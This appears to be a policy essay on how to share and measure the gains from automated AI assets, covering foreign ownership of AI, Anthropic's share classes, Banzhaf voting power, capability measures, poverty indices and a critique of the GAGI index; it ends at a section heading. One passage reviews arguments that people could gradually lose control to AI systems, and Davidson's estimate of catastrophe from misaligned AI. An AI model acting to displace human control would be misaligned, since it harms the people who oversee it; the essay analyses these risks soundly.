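Differences in ownership between countries could last longer than those within them, because no world government taxes rich countries to pay poor ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the poorest countries' underused labour, which becomes much more productive when a country imports machines and know-how. If machines did the work, poor countries would lose that advantage, and each country's income per person would depend roughly on how much capital it started with.

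Oil or minerals would help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because energy is plentiful there. But a data centre's location doesn't determine who earns the profits. Trammell and Patel note that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, and the same could become true of its computing.

Most countries probably own few AI assets, though nobody has published a good count. Patel guesses that Nigeria doesn't own much of Anthropic or of SK Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips. Statistics on foreign investment usually show which country's shares investors hold but not how much of the money is in AI. Funds based in places such as Luxembourg and Ireland make the final owners harder to trace. Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands have companies that the AI industry would find hard to replace, but foreign investors own parts of them.

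A country can use AI widely while owning little of it. ChatGPT has a vast number of users in India, but using it gives them no claim on OpenAI's profits. How much this matters depends on where the profits go. Imas compares AI with electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and firms that used it, and with social media, where the platforms kept most of the money. If freely available models stay only a few months behind the best ones, companies everywhere could profit from AI, and a country could share in the gains by holding a broad global stock fund. If a few private laboratories kept the gains, the country would need to own part of those laboratories.

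Trammell thinks poor countries should start buying capital now, through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' investments. He would also keep training people to use AI, in case full automation takes a long time. Buying early is attractive because returns after automation might be so high that modest savings would support many people. However, a poor government has to find the money today, and buying foreign shares leaves it less to spend on needs such as clinics.

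## Who controls the automated assets, and can control be measured?

Owning an asset usually combines a right to the income it produces with a right to decide how people use it, but an owner can have one without the other. For example, a country that buys shares in a foreign AI company may collect part of its profits for decades without any say in what the company does.

Companies separate the right to profits from the right to vote by issuing several kinds of share. A non-voting share pays the same dividend as an ordinary one but carries no vote, while a multiple-vote share carries extra votes. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of hers has ten votes while the others have one, she receives a tenth of the profits but has 100 of the 190 votes, enough to win every election. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg,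 2026) reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, separates income from control more completely than most companies. The table combines the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the board seats Zinner describes in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

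| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one jointly owned share | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
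| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, but neither stake carries a general vote. The founders jointly hold a share that pays nothing but carries 50.1% of the vote, more than all other shareholders combined. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their income from the company but not their voting power. Anthropic has also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, which gives the fund a claim on profits but no general vote.

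It is less obvious who controls Anthropic as a whole. The general vote, which the founders dominate, elects only three directors. The trust elects the other four, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company anyway, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. An economist who recorded only ownership would conclude that Amazon and Google have major power over Anthropic and that the trust has none.

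### From charity to kill switches

Plans for sharing AI's gains also differ in how much control they give people, and Trammell and Ho rank the main ones from least to most. Philanthropy gives recipients no control over capital. A UBI gives them a little, because they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate firms that do business in the country. A sovereign wealth fund adds shareholder rights, which the state keeps even if a firm moves abroad. Universal basic capital (UBC) lets citizens receive the dividends and cast the shareholder votes themselves.

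The most extreme option is UBC with kill switches, in which each citizen would own particular machines and have a device to redirect them, shut them down or destroy them. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly. They include it because switching off a machine would do what a strike does now.

Trammell and Ho base their case for control on history. Industrial employers needed workers who lived in cities and could read, and such workers could organise and strike for political rights. If that need helped create democracy and the welfare state, both might weaken once robots do the work. But rich countries already support the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, and Trammell and Ho suggest how that support could continue. A rich person who evades tax faces punishment by a legal system that other taxpayers finance, and those taxpayers keep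 paying because they would be punished too if they stopped.

That arrangement doesn't depend on anyone's labour, but a crisis or a new bargain among the wealthy could upset it. The example of the elderly is also weaker evidence than it seems, because workers expect to grow old and so have a personal reason to defend pensions. The owners of automated industry would have no such reason to defend a basic income. Support for people who have been disabled all their lives is better evidence, since most taxpayers will never be in their position.

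Trammell and Ho acknowledge that control has more than one dimension. Universal basic capital (UBC) paid in non-voting shares would give citizens a stake without a vote, like Amazon's stake in Anthropic. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give them more influence than millions of small holdings would.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies and governments even if no AI system tried to seize power. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If machines replace these people, the government has less reason to listen to its citizens.

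Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens' taxes. The comparison shows a problem with any plan to replace wages with public payments. The payments protect people's incomes, but also make them dependent on the state just as it stops relying on them. A successful UBI could therefore raise people's consumption while reducing their control.

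In the milder version of the scenario, called relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous through dividends or transfers while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Income and consumption statistics would look excellent. In the severe version, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson disputes the economic part of the argument. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything above that. An owner can also let AI run a business without oversight and still keep the profits. Davidson expects power to concentrate in a few owners, executives and officials. He guesses that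 this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power to AI that does what its developers want.

The two outcomes would feel much the same to someone outside the small group, but they would differ in a measure of governance shares. If Davidson is right, a few people's shares rise as everyone else's fall. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people's combined share falls below 100% because AI systems hold the rest.

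Davidson's argument assumes that owners stay in control of what they own. Millidge (2025), in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, doubts this, citing Europe's landed aristocracy, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. New wealth came from factories and railways, and most of it went to new firms in which landowners held no stake. One commenter objected that the nobility's heirs are still very rich on average, and another replied that few of them still live on rents from land. If the first commenter is right, the aristocrats kept a good income after losing control.

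Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for a different reason: they describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and they include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. Technologies have usually provoked conflict, and conflict has changed how people used them. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the opposition could still lose, especially if it formed after police and armies had been automated.

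### Counting decisive votes

Votes are the part of control that is easiest to measure, but a holder's percentage of the votes can be misleading. The Banzhaf index measures how often a holder's votes decide the outcome. It considers every possible coalition, meaning every group of holders who might vote the same way. A holder is decisive in a coalition that wins with their votes and loses without them. If *s* is the number of coalitions in which a holder is decisive, the first holder's power is

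*s*₁/(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ).

If three holders have 50, 30 and 20 votes and 51 are needed to win, the winning coalitions are 50 with 30, 50 with 20, and all three together. The largest holder is decisive in every winning coalition. Each of the others is decisive only when it is the largest holder's sole partner.

| Votes (51 needed) | Times each holder is decisive | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 30 and 20 | 3, 1 and 1 | 60%, 20% and 20% |
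| 48, 47 and 5 | 2, 2 and 2 | One third each |
| 60, 35 and 5 | 4, 0 and 0 | 100%, 0% and 0% |

In the second company, the holder with 5 votes has as much power as the holder with 48, but in the third it has none. A government that took 5% of OpenAI, as has reportedly been discussed, could be in either position or anywhere between. *Don't Be a Dummy* (2010) gives a similar example, in which a holder with 51 votes has complete control and the others, with 20, 19 and 10, have none.

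Researchers have calculated voting power indices from real ownership records. *The Relationship Between Shareholding Concentration and Shareholder Voting Power in British Companies* (1988) found that voting power was more concentrated than ownership in every company in its sample. Leech's *Minority Control* later used ownership data for 444 large British companies with no majority shareholder, and found the Banzhaf index more useful than its main alternative, the Shapley-Shubik index.

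The law professor Jonathon Zytnick summarises his similar work on American companies in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power*. He measures how often the largest shareholder is decisive across all the ways the others could vote. Where that shareholder owned between 25% and 30%, the figure was above 80% in roughly two-thirds of companies and above 99% in nearly a third. Even some holders with about 20% were decisive more than 99% of the time. The size of the largest stake explained only about half of the differences in voting power between companies, but the size combined with how concentrated the other large stakes were explained 84%.

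Delaware, where many American companies are registered, no longer treats a shareholder with less than a third of the votes as controlling a company on the basis of stock alone. Many of the holders Zytnick identifies have less than a third but could still dominate a vote.

The index also shows what citizens gain by voting together. Suppose an investor has 40 votes, six citizens have ten each, and a decision needs 51. If the citizens vote separately, the investor has 61% of the power and the citizens have 39%, although they own 60% of the votes. If they place their shares in a fund that votes as one, the fund has all the power, but each citizen's influence then depends on how the fund makes its decisions.

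The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some shareholders are allies. If the holders with 30 and 20 votes in the first company secretly agreed to vote together, each side would have 50 votes and need the other's consent. The largest holder's power would drop from 60% to 50% with no change in the published figures. In a study of the French group Lafarge, Levy found that hidden coalitions, and assumptions about how small shareholders vote, could change the balance of power between the main owners. Indirect holdings make control harder to measure, because one company may own shares in another through several others.

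### Control without votes

Anthropic's founders together hold 50.1% of the general vote, which gives them all the power in an ordinary majority vote. The company warns Class A holders in its filing that they generally can't affect the outcome. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, however, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Calculating power from the general vote also leaves out the trust's four directors, who could outvote the other three on the board. But the right to appoint directors gives less control than the right to make the decisions, because directors can disagree with whoever elected them.

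Vetoes can matter more than votes. If the holder with 5 votes gets a veto in the company where the others have 60 and 35, any proposal the veto covers needs the support of both that holder and the one with 60. The small holder's power on those matters rises from zero to a half. A public fund could use such a veto to stop a company from moving its assets abroad, but not to make the company build anything.

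Suppliers and lenders may have influence through contracts. Zinner reports that Anthropic's suppliers have rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He adds that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Governments can also control assets they don't own. For example, a regulator that can close a data centre has more power over it than most shareholders do.

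Public ownership puts several steps between a citizen and a decision. Citizens elect a legislature, which may choose ministers or a commission, as in Senator Bernie Sanders's AI fund bill. These people, or the managers they hire, vote the shares. Citizens can lose influence at each step. The Trump administration demanded a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel when replacing an earlier grant. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) support public stakes in companies but complain that the government acquired this one with little or no public debate. Americans came to own part of Intel collectively without choosing to, however high the return on the shares.

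People abroad have even less say. A nurse in Lagos may depend every day on an AI system run by an American company, but she can't vote for the officials who regulate it. She could buy a share in the company, but its vote would almost never change an outcome. If the US government bought a majority of the company, control would pass from its shareholders to a state that answers to about 4% of the world's population.

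### What statisticians could record

No single number covers votes, appointments, vetoes and regulation, and any weights for combining them would be arbitrary. Publishing several indicators for each major AI company or public fund would be more informative.

| Indicator | Already published? |
|---|---|
| Votes held by each large shareholder, by class of share | Yes for listed companies, rarely for private ones |
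| Voting power, from the Banzhaf index | In academic studies, not as a regular official series |
| Who can appoint and remove each director | Usually, in a listed company's charter and filings |
| Vetoes and rights held by lenders and suppliers | Partly, in company filings |
| How a public fund votes, and who can dismiss its managers | By some funds, including Norway's |
| Part of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Not systematically |
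| Money that AI systems spend without human supervision | Not systematically |
| Part of a company's users who can vote for a government that regulates it | No, but could be estimated from users' countries |

The two indicators of AI decision-making that Kulveit and colleagues propose would be the hardest to collect. A manager who approves an AI system's recommendation after ten seconds has formally made the decision. Statisticians could record how often managers reject such recommendations, but a low rate might mean that the advice is good or that nobody checks it. Auditors could tell the difference by inserting deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the managers approve.

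### Is control worth having for its own sake?

Many investors give up control willingly. Amazon and Google put billions of dollars into shares without general votes, and the public bought Class A shares despite the warning in the filing. People can still profit from assets they don't control, and investors in such companies often have. According to figures in Lichtenberg, technology companies that listed with several classes of stock since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't show that limiting shareholders' votes causes good returns, because the founders of the most promising companies may simply be best placed to demand extra votes.

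Shareholders can tolerate this because they can sell, and because courts protect their claim on profits. Someone who depends on a basic income from the state can't sell her claim to it and buy another. She needs control mainly to stop others from taking the income away, which requires much less than running the economy. A right to block cuts to the payments, or to dismiss a fund's managers, might protect her better than a vote on every investment. For this purpose, the most useful measure of control would be how easily the people who pay for a benefit could withdraw it without the recipients' consent.

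Davidson goes further and argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if it reliably pursued their interests, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A patient loses little by letting a better-informed surgeon decide where to cut, but she chose to have the operation and can find another surgeon next time. Davidson's argument doesn't require people to give up the equivalent power over AI.

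Kulveit and colleagues think that losing the ability to direct resources would be an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell. A thought experiment can separate this claim from the argument that people need control to protect their quality of life. Suppose two towns have identical services, guaranteed forever, but only the first can change what its machines produce. Anyone who would rather live in the first town values control for its own sake. Capability theorists count political participation as part of a good life, which is one reason to prefer that town. But no real guarantee lasts forever, so the experiment can't show how much people value control in practice because they want security.

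Control also differs from income and consumption because growth can't give everyone more of it. If AI makes an economy ten times larger, every household can consume more, but the governance shares in any one asset still add up to at most 100%. One group's share can rise only if another's falls, so a measure of control can show how AI redistributes power but not that everyone has gained.

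## What would a capabilities measure count?

The capability approach counts what each person can actually do and be. It tries to cover control, which a measure of consumption leaves out, as well as health, learning and most of what people do with their days, which a measure of control leaves out. Amartya Sen began to set out the approach in the 1970s. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) reached it by objecting to two more familiar methods, which judge people by the resources they have or by how satisfied they feel.

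### The disabled man and his neighbour

Suppose a disabled man gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as his healthy neighbour does, and a government has $60,000 a year to divide between them. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, total satisfaction is highest when the neighbour gets $40,000 and the man gets $20,000. Sen objects that the man, who already gets less satisfaction from the same income, then receives less income too. Sen doesn't claim that every disabled person is in this position. A man whose life would be much better with a wheelchair may gain more from extra money than his neighbour, and the same rule would then favour him.

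The government could aim to make the two equally satisfied instead, which would usually mean giving the disabled man more. But he may be cheerful by nature, or expect little, or believe that a reward awaits him after death. If he is as satisfied as his neighbour, he loses his claim to help, even though he still can't leave the house. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* calls this kind of adaptation to bad conditions "adaptive preferences".

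Judging by resources fails the man in a different way. Rawls's primary goods, such as income, rights and opportunities, are resources. If the man and his neighbour both have an income of $40,000 and the same legal rights, they count as equally well off. But the man may spend $12,000 of his income on equipment and carers to do what his neighbour does for free, and no income will get him into a library that has only stairs. Sen calls this way of judging "fetishism" because it treats goods as the advantage itself and ignores what they do for a particular person.

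He concludes that the man lacks a basic capability, the ability to move about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines a functioning as something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or travelling, and a capability as the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who is fasting may be as undernourished as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could eat. Conversion factors determine what someone can do with a resource. They may be personal, like the man's disability, environmental, like the library's stairs, or social, like the lack of credit that kept the farmer from following a chatbot's advice on fertiliser.

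A conversion factor can also increase what someone gains. A chatbot that describes photographs may help a blind user more than a sighted one.

### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

Anyone using the approach has to decide which capabilities matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, planning one's own life, belonging with others, contact with nature, play, and control over one's environment. She thinks governments owe every citizen a minimum of each, and that more of one can't make up for a shortfall in another. Control over one's environment includes taking part in the political decisions that govern one's life, as well as material rights such as holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others. By this standard, a person who lived well on AI dividends but had no say in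 public decisions would still lack something her government owed her.

Sen declined to set a fixed list of capabilities. He thinks the right list depends on the society and the purpose of the exercise, and that people should choose it through public discussion rather than take it from a theorist.

Transformative AI would support both Sen's case for leaving the list open and Nussbaum's case for specifying one. Nussbaum's right to seek work on equal terms could still be met under full automation, because everyone would be equally unable to find work. A list drawn up for an economy of workers would need rewriting, which Sen's view allows. But a government that is free to rewrite the list could also drop political participation, perhaps when it no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes. A fixed list would at least make the omission obvious.

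### Counting deprivations

Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a method that works with any list of dimensions. Researchers set a minimum for each dimension, count how many minimums each person misses, and decide how many shortfalls make someone poor. The table shows the poor members of a group of ten people, where a person counts as poor if they fall short on at least two of five equally weighted dimensions.

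| | Health | Learning | Housing | Useful activity | Starting projects | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Short | Short | | | | 2 |
| Ben | Short | | | Short | Short | 3 |
| Chloe | | Short | Short | Short | Short | 4 |

The headcount *H* is the share of people who are poor, here 3/10 = 0.3. The intensity *A* is the average share of dimensions on which poor people fall short, here (2/5 + 3/5 + 4/5)/3 = 0.6. The index is

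*M* = *H* × *A* = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

The index equals the nine shortfalls of the poor divided by the 50 that ten people could have, or 0.18. If Ana also lost her home, the headcount would stay at 0.3 but the index would rise to 0.20, so the index reflects poor people becoming poorer.

Now suppose a free AI tutor removes the shortfalls in learning. Ana has only one shortfall left, so she no longer counts as poor. Ben and Chloe have three each, and the index falls to 0.12. An income measure would miss this gain because nobody's income has changed. But the index overstates the gain. The tutor removed two shortfalls, yet the index counts three fewer, because the method ignores Ana's health shortfall once she is no longer poor.

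The best-known application is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with researchers at Oxford. It uses ten indicators of health, education and living standards, such as nutrition, school attendance and electricity, and counts people as poor if the indicators they fall short on make up at least a third of the total weight. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion people as poor, or 18.9% of the population of 108 countries. That is 51.5 million more than in the previous update and the first increase since the index began in 2010, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026).

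The indicators mostly record functionings, because these are easier to observe in household surveys than opportunities are. An undernourished adult counts the same way whether she is fasting or can't afford food. This rarely matters in the poorest countries, since few people there go hungry by choice. It would matter much more in a rich automated economy, where many people might choose not to study or work.

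### The Human Development Index

UNDP's older measure, the Human Development Index (HDI), describes countries, not individuals. It scores each country from 0 to 1 on health, education and income, multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. The health score is life expectancy minus 20, divided by 65. The education score combines the schooling adults have had with the schooling children can expect. The income score rises with the logarithm of national income per head, up to $75,000.

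Global progress on the HDI has almost stopped. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the index rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. At the current pace, the world will reach what UNDP calls "very high" human development around 2060. Before the pandemic, it was on course to get there around 2030. AI use grew quickly in the same period, but any benefits to human development may take years to appear in the index because life expectancy and years of schooling change slowly. A doctor who makes better diagnoses with AI this year may add to life expectancy only over decades.

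UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), the previous year's report, argues that AI's effect on development depends less on what the technology can do than on how people decide to design and use it. In its survey of 21 countries, about a fifth of respondents already used AI, and about two-thirds of respondents outside the most developed group of countries expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. The report also found that ChatGPT's answers were culturally closer to those of people in the most developed countries, which may be a conversion factor that works against everyone else. These findings concern use, expectations and the models themselves, so they don't show that anyone has become healthier or better educated. To address this gap, the report recommends that developers supplement the usual tests of AI performance and safety with tests of how a system affects human development,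 according to a summary by Islamic Economics Project (2025).

### Four capabilities that AI could change

Such tests would need to go beyond the statistics that governments already collect. The table lists four capabilities that AI could expand or reduce, each with a survey question that measures it more closely than those statistics do.

| Capability | Usual statistic | A closer question |
|---|---|---|
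| Being healthy | Life expectancy | If you fell ill tomorrow, could you get effective treatment within a week? |
| Learning | Years of schooling | Could you learn a skill you wanted, and still use it if your AI service ended? |
| Useful activity | Employment rate | Could you find something to do, paid or unpaid, that other people rely on? |
| Starting projects | New businesses registered | Could you start something new without the permission of one company or official? |

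A pupil who practises algebra with an AI tutor gains a capability. If she has the model do her homework instead, she may get the same marks and complete as many years of school but learn no algebra. A test without AI would reveal the difference, but it might be too strict, since few people now worry that adults can't do long division by hand. How much her lack of algebra matters depends partly on whether she can count on keeping the AI.

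The employment rate would become useless if machines did nearly all paid work, because it would show almost everyone as deprived. Some people without jobs would be raising children, coaching a team or running a choir, and others would have nothing to do that anybody needed. The bookkeeper who lost her job and kept her salary could be in either group.

The other measures are most likely to miss the capability to start projects. Suppose a village has enough money to build a new water system, and AI agents could design it, order the parts and schedule the work. If one company controls all the agents good enough for the job and won't let the village use them at any price, the residents can't go ahead. Measures of income and access would miss this problem, because the residents have adequate incomes and may use a chatbot every day.

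Some refusals are justified, such as a company's refusal to help someone design a dangerous virus, so researchers shouldn't count every refusal as a lost capability. They could instead record how many independent providers would take on a legitimate project, and whether a person who is refused gets a reason and a chance to appeal.

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) proposes judging the whole economy this way. Ruan defines an AI system's value as the lasting difference it makes to people's capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it. In this theory, gains elsewhere can't offset a loss below certain critical thresholds, so cheaper entertainment would never make up for a closed hospital. Ruan deliberately gives no formula, arguing that a society should settle its value judgements before anyone hides them in an equation. That is reasonable, but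 the thresholds need more defence, because taken strictly they would forbid a policy that pushed one person slightly below a threshold even if it cured a disease for millions.

### A claim to benefit

A capabilities measure doesn't show that people are entitled to a share of AI's gains. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who contributed nothing to them. An opportunity to benefit wouldn't satisfy this claim, so it requires more than a capability. But the claim is separate from any right to help govern the technology, whereas Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes political participation.

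One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments starts from human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. More fundamentally, people have rights to the nutrition, health, education and shelter that a minimally decent life requires. If a technology is the only way or the best feasible way to secure these, those who control it may have a duty to provide it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that AI is necessary in this sense yet for most of its uses, but they think it could become so.

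They also admit that the argument is "capped". Once everyone's basic rights are met, it supports no further claim to benefit from technology. If AI made everyone healthy, educated and well housed, and a hundred families then kept all the remaining gains, the human-rights argument would give no grounds for objecting.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply in part that the cap can rise. What counts as a decent life depends on the era, so if AI makes much better health care possible, people may become entitled to it. Two of their other arguments have no cap. One is that beneficence requires people to do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice, whether or not anyone is in need. The other is that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. For example, a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age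 of five than one born in a high-income country. The same argument applies to inequality among rich people.

The argument from beneficence is the easier of the two to resist, because advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small relative to the possible gains, though they grant that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters. If the claim has a cap, an index of basic capabilities can show whether it has been satisfied, but an uncapped claim also requires measuring how people share the gains above the minimum.

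### Who chooses, and for whom?

Critics of capability measures ask why anyone should accept a list that philosophers or statisticians drew up. One answer is to let a legislature decide. Mexico's congress wrote the dimensions of its official poverty measure into law in 2004, naming schooling, health care, social security, housing and food alongside income. A legislature can still leave out whatever would embarrass it, and the available data also limit the choice. The global MPI has no indicator of work or political voice, partly because the surveys it relies on don't cover them in enough countries.

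Even a democratic list may be paternalistic towards people who don't share its values. A woman who has no interest in politics or volunteering might resent an official finding that she is deprived. Sen and Nussbaum can reply that they care whether she could take part, not whether she does, and that having the option does her no harm. That answers the complaint about her choices, but if a government spends $2,000 a year per person on community workshops that she will never visit, she might still prefer the cash. The case for public provision is stronger for opportunities she couldn't buy by herself, such as a working court system or a choice of AI providers.

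The MPI and the HDI would also become less informative if AI made everyone much richer. The MPI is already of little use in rich countries, where nearly everyone has electricity and clean water. If AI brought every household in the world above all ten minimums, the index would be zero whether people shared the remaining wealth equally or one family owned it all. The HDI has a similar limit, since a country that already had an income of $75,000 a head would not raise its income score even if that income grew tenfold.

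The obvious remedy is to raise the minimums as technology improves. Sen justifies this with Adam Smith's observation that a labourer in eighteenth-century England needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame, though the ancient Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen. The capability is the same in both periods, but achieving it takes more goods in a richer society. If people come to deal with banks, landlords and public offices through AI agents, someone without an agent may be unable to do what everyone could once do by telephone. Raising the minimums makes progress harder to follow, because the index could rise even while everyone's life improved. Publishing one series with fixed minimums and another with updated ones would largely solve this.

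### The price of an extra year of life

Any index that combines several dimensions sets how much of one makes up for a loss in another, even if its designers never say so. Sen acknowledged in 1979 that weighting capabilities was a serious problem and that the right weights would depend on the culture. The economist Martin Ravallion showed in 2012 that the trade-offs implicit in the Human Development Index (HDI) can be very strange.

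In the formula for the Human Development Index (HDI), an extra year of life expectancy is worth about as much as $58 more income per person in a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000 a head. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000 a head, it is worth about $5,200. A government that used the HDI to choose between projects would therefore value an extra year of life expectancy about 90 times as much in the rich country, which few people would defend if they saw the figures. The gap is much smaller as a share of income, but the extra year is still worth more in the rich country, at about 10% of income compared with 6% in the poor one.

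Equal weights are no more neutral than others, because splitting health into two dimensions would double its influence. Researchers can reduce the problem by checking whether their conclusions hold under other weights. Alkire and her colleagues recalculated the global MPI, giving each of its three dimensions half the total weight in turn, and most comparisons between countries gave the same result. This check helps less when AI improves one dimension and damages another, because the weights then determine whether the overall change is a gain.

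### Weights from people's own preferences

The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposes to avoid both the paternalism and the arbitrary weights by asking how much income each person would give up to have the other things that matter to them. Suppose someone who is ill has an income of $40,000 and would give up at most $10,000 of it to be healthy. She judges her present life to be as good as being healthy on $30,000, so Fleurbaey would count $30,000 as her "equivalent income". If an AI system then found a cure and she received it free, her equivalent income would rise to $40,000 while her actual income stayed the same.

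The weights vary from person to person. A pianist and a radio presenter might each have an income of $40,000 and the same hand injury, but the pianist might give up $25,000 to recover and the presenter only $5,000. Their equivalent incomes would be $15,000 and $35,000, although an index with fixed weights would give them the same score.

The method also handles many cases of adaptation better than a satisfaction survey does. Sen's disabled man might be cheerful enough to report the same satisfaction as his neighbour and still be willing to give up $15,000 a year to walk. If he no longer wants to walk at all, the method fails too, and only an independent list of capabilities would record his loss.

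It can also put a figure on the loss of work. If the bookkeeper's $45,000 salary is replaced and she would give up $8,000 of it to have a useful job again, her equivalent income is $37,000. Fleurbaey and his co-authors have also estimated such trade-offs from life-satisfaction data instead of asking people directly. Using that approach with the gap between unemployed people and others in the Gallup data would put her at about $14,600. The estimate depends heavily on the method, and the lower figure is based on the assumption that unemployment causes the whole gap.

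Equivalent income still requires the researcher to choose a reference state. Full health is an easy choice, but it is unclear whether the reference for work should be having a job or not needing one. The bookkeeper falls short of the first, while a factory worker who would be glad to stop falls short of the second until a machine replaces him. AI may also influence preferences more than the method allows. Ruan warns that AI systems can create or narrow the wants they satisfy. If a chatbot companion persuaded a lonely man that he didn't need friends, he would pay less to have some, and his equivalent income would rise.

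### Two indices for whole countries

Chad Jones and the economist Peter Klenow applied a similar idea to countries in *Beyond GDP?* (2016), using one set of preferences for everyone. They imagine a person who doesn't know who she will be, comparing a random life in the United States with a random life elsewhere. A country's score is the fraction of American consumption that would make the two equally attractive to her. In 2005 France's GDP per head was 67% of the American level and its consumption was 60%. France scored 92% because the French lived about three years longer, had less inequality and worked 535 hours a year per person, compared with 877 in the United States.

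The GAGI index, from Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, is much simpler. Kandasamy designed it to warn governments when the gains from automation aren't reaching people, using only data that statistical agencies already publish. The formula is

*GAGI* = (1 − *G*) × *Y* / *P*, divided by its value in 2010,

where *G* is the Gini coefficient, *Y* is GDP per head after adjustment for inflation, and *P* is the consumer price index. Sen himself proposed multiplying average income by 1 − *G* in 1976. The index has no term for health, learning or any other capability.

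The measures would give different results if many people lost their jobs to machines but kept their full incomes, as the bookkeeper did. The table assumes that output, prices and health stay the same.

| Measure | Who sets the weights | Effect of losing work but not income |
|---|---|---|
| HDI | UNDP | None |
| Alkire-Foster index | Whoever designs it | Worse only if it includes useful activity and some of these people count as poor |
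| Equivalent income | Each person | Lower for those who want work, higher for those glad to stop |
| Jones and Klenow | The researchers, for everyone | Better, because it counts time away from work as leisure |
| GAGI | Kandasamy | None |

Jones and Klenow's treatment of leisure is sensible for comparing French and American holidays, but it would count mass unemployment as progress if consumption held up. A version for an automated economy would need to distinguish free time that people want from time they don't know how to fill.

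GAGI's more basic fault is that it adjusts for inflation twice. Its formula takes a GDP figure that is already adjusted for inflation and divides it by consumer prices. If every price and every income doubled, nobody would be better or worse off, but GAGI would fall by half. Kandasamy defends the second adjustment by pointing out that GDP and household budgets cover different goods. That is a good reason to replace the GDP price index with consumer prices, but not to use both. Kandasamy hasn't yet tested a version with a single adjustment, but expects the difference to be small compared with the effect of inequality.

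The paper's American figures suggest the opposite. The US Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418 over the period, which lowers GAGI by 3%. Consumer prices rose 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers it by about 20%. The widening gap between GDP and GAGI after 2022, which Kandasamy notes coincided with the spread of generative AI, is therefore probably mostly due to inflation. As an illustration, Kandasamy suggests that a government might act when the index falls to 0.85. With 3% inflation a year and no change in output or inequality, the index would fall from 1 to 0.74 in a decade, well below that level, even without any automation.

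## How does each measure register shared ownership of automated assets?

A government can share the gains from automated assets by taxing their owners, holding shares, giving shares to citizens, or getting companies to provide free services. Two of these policies can look identical on one measure and very different on another. The differences are easiest to calculate in a very small economy.

### Ten households and one firm

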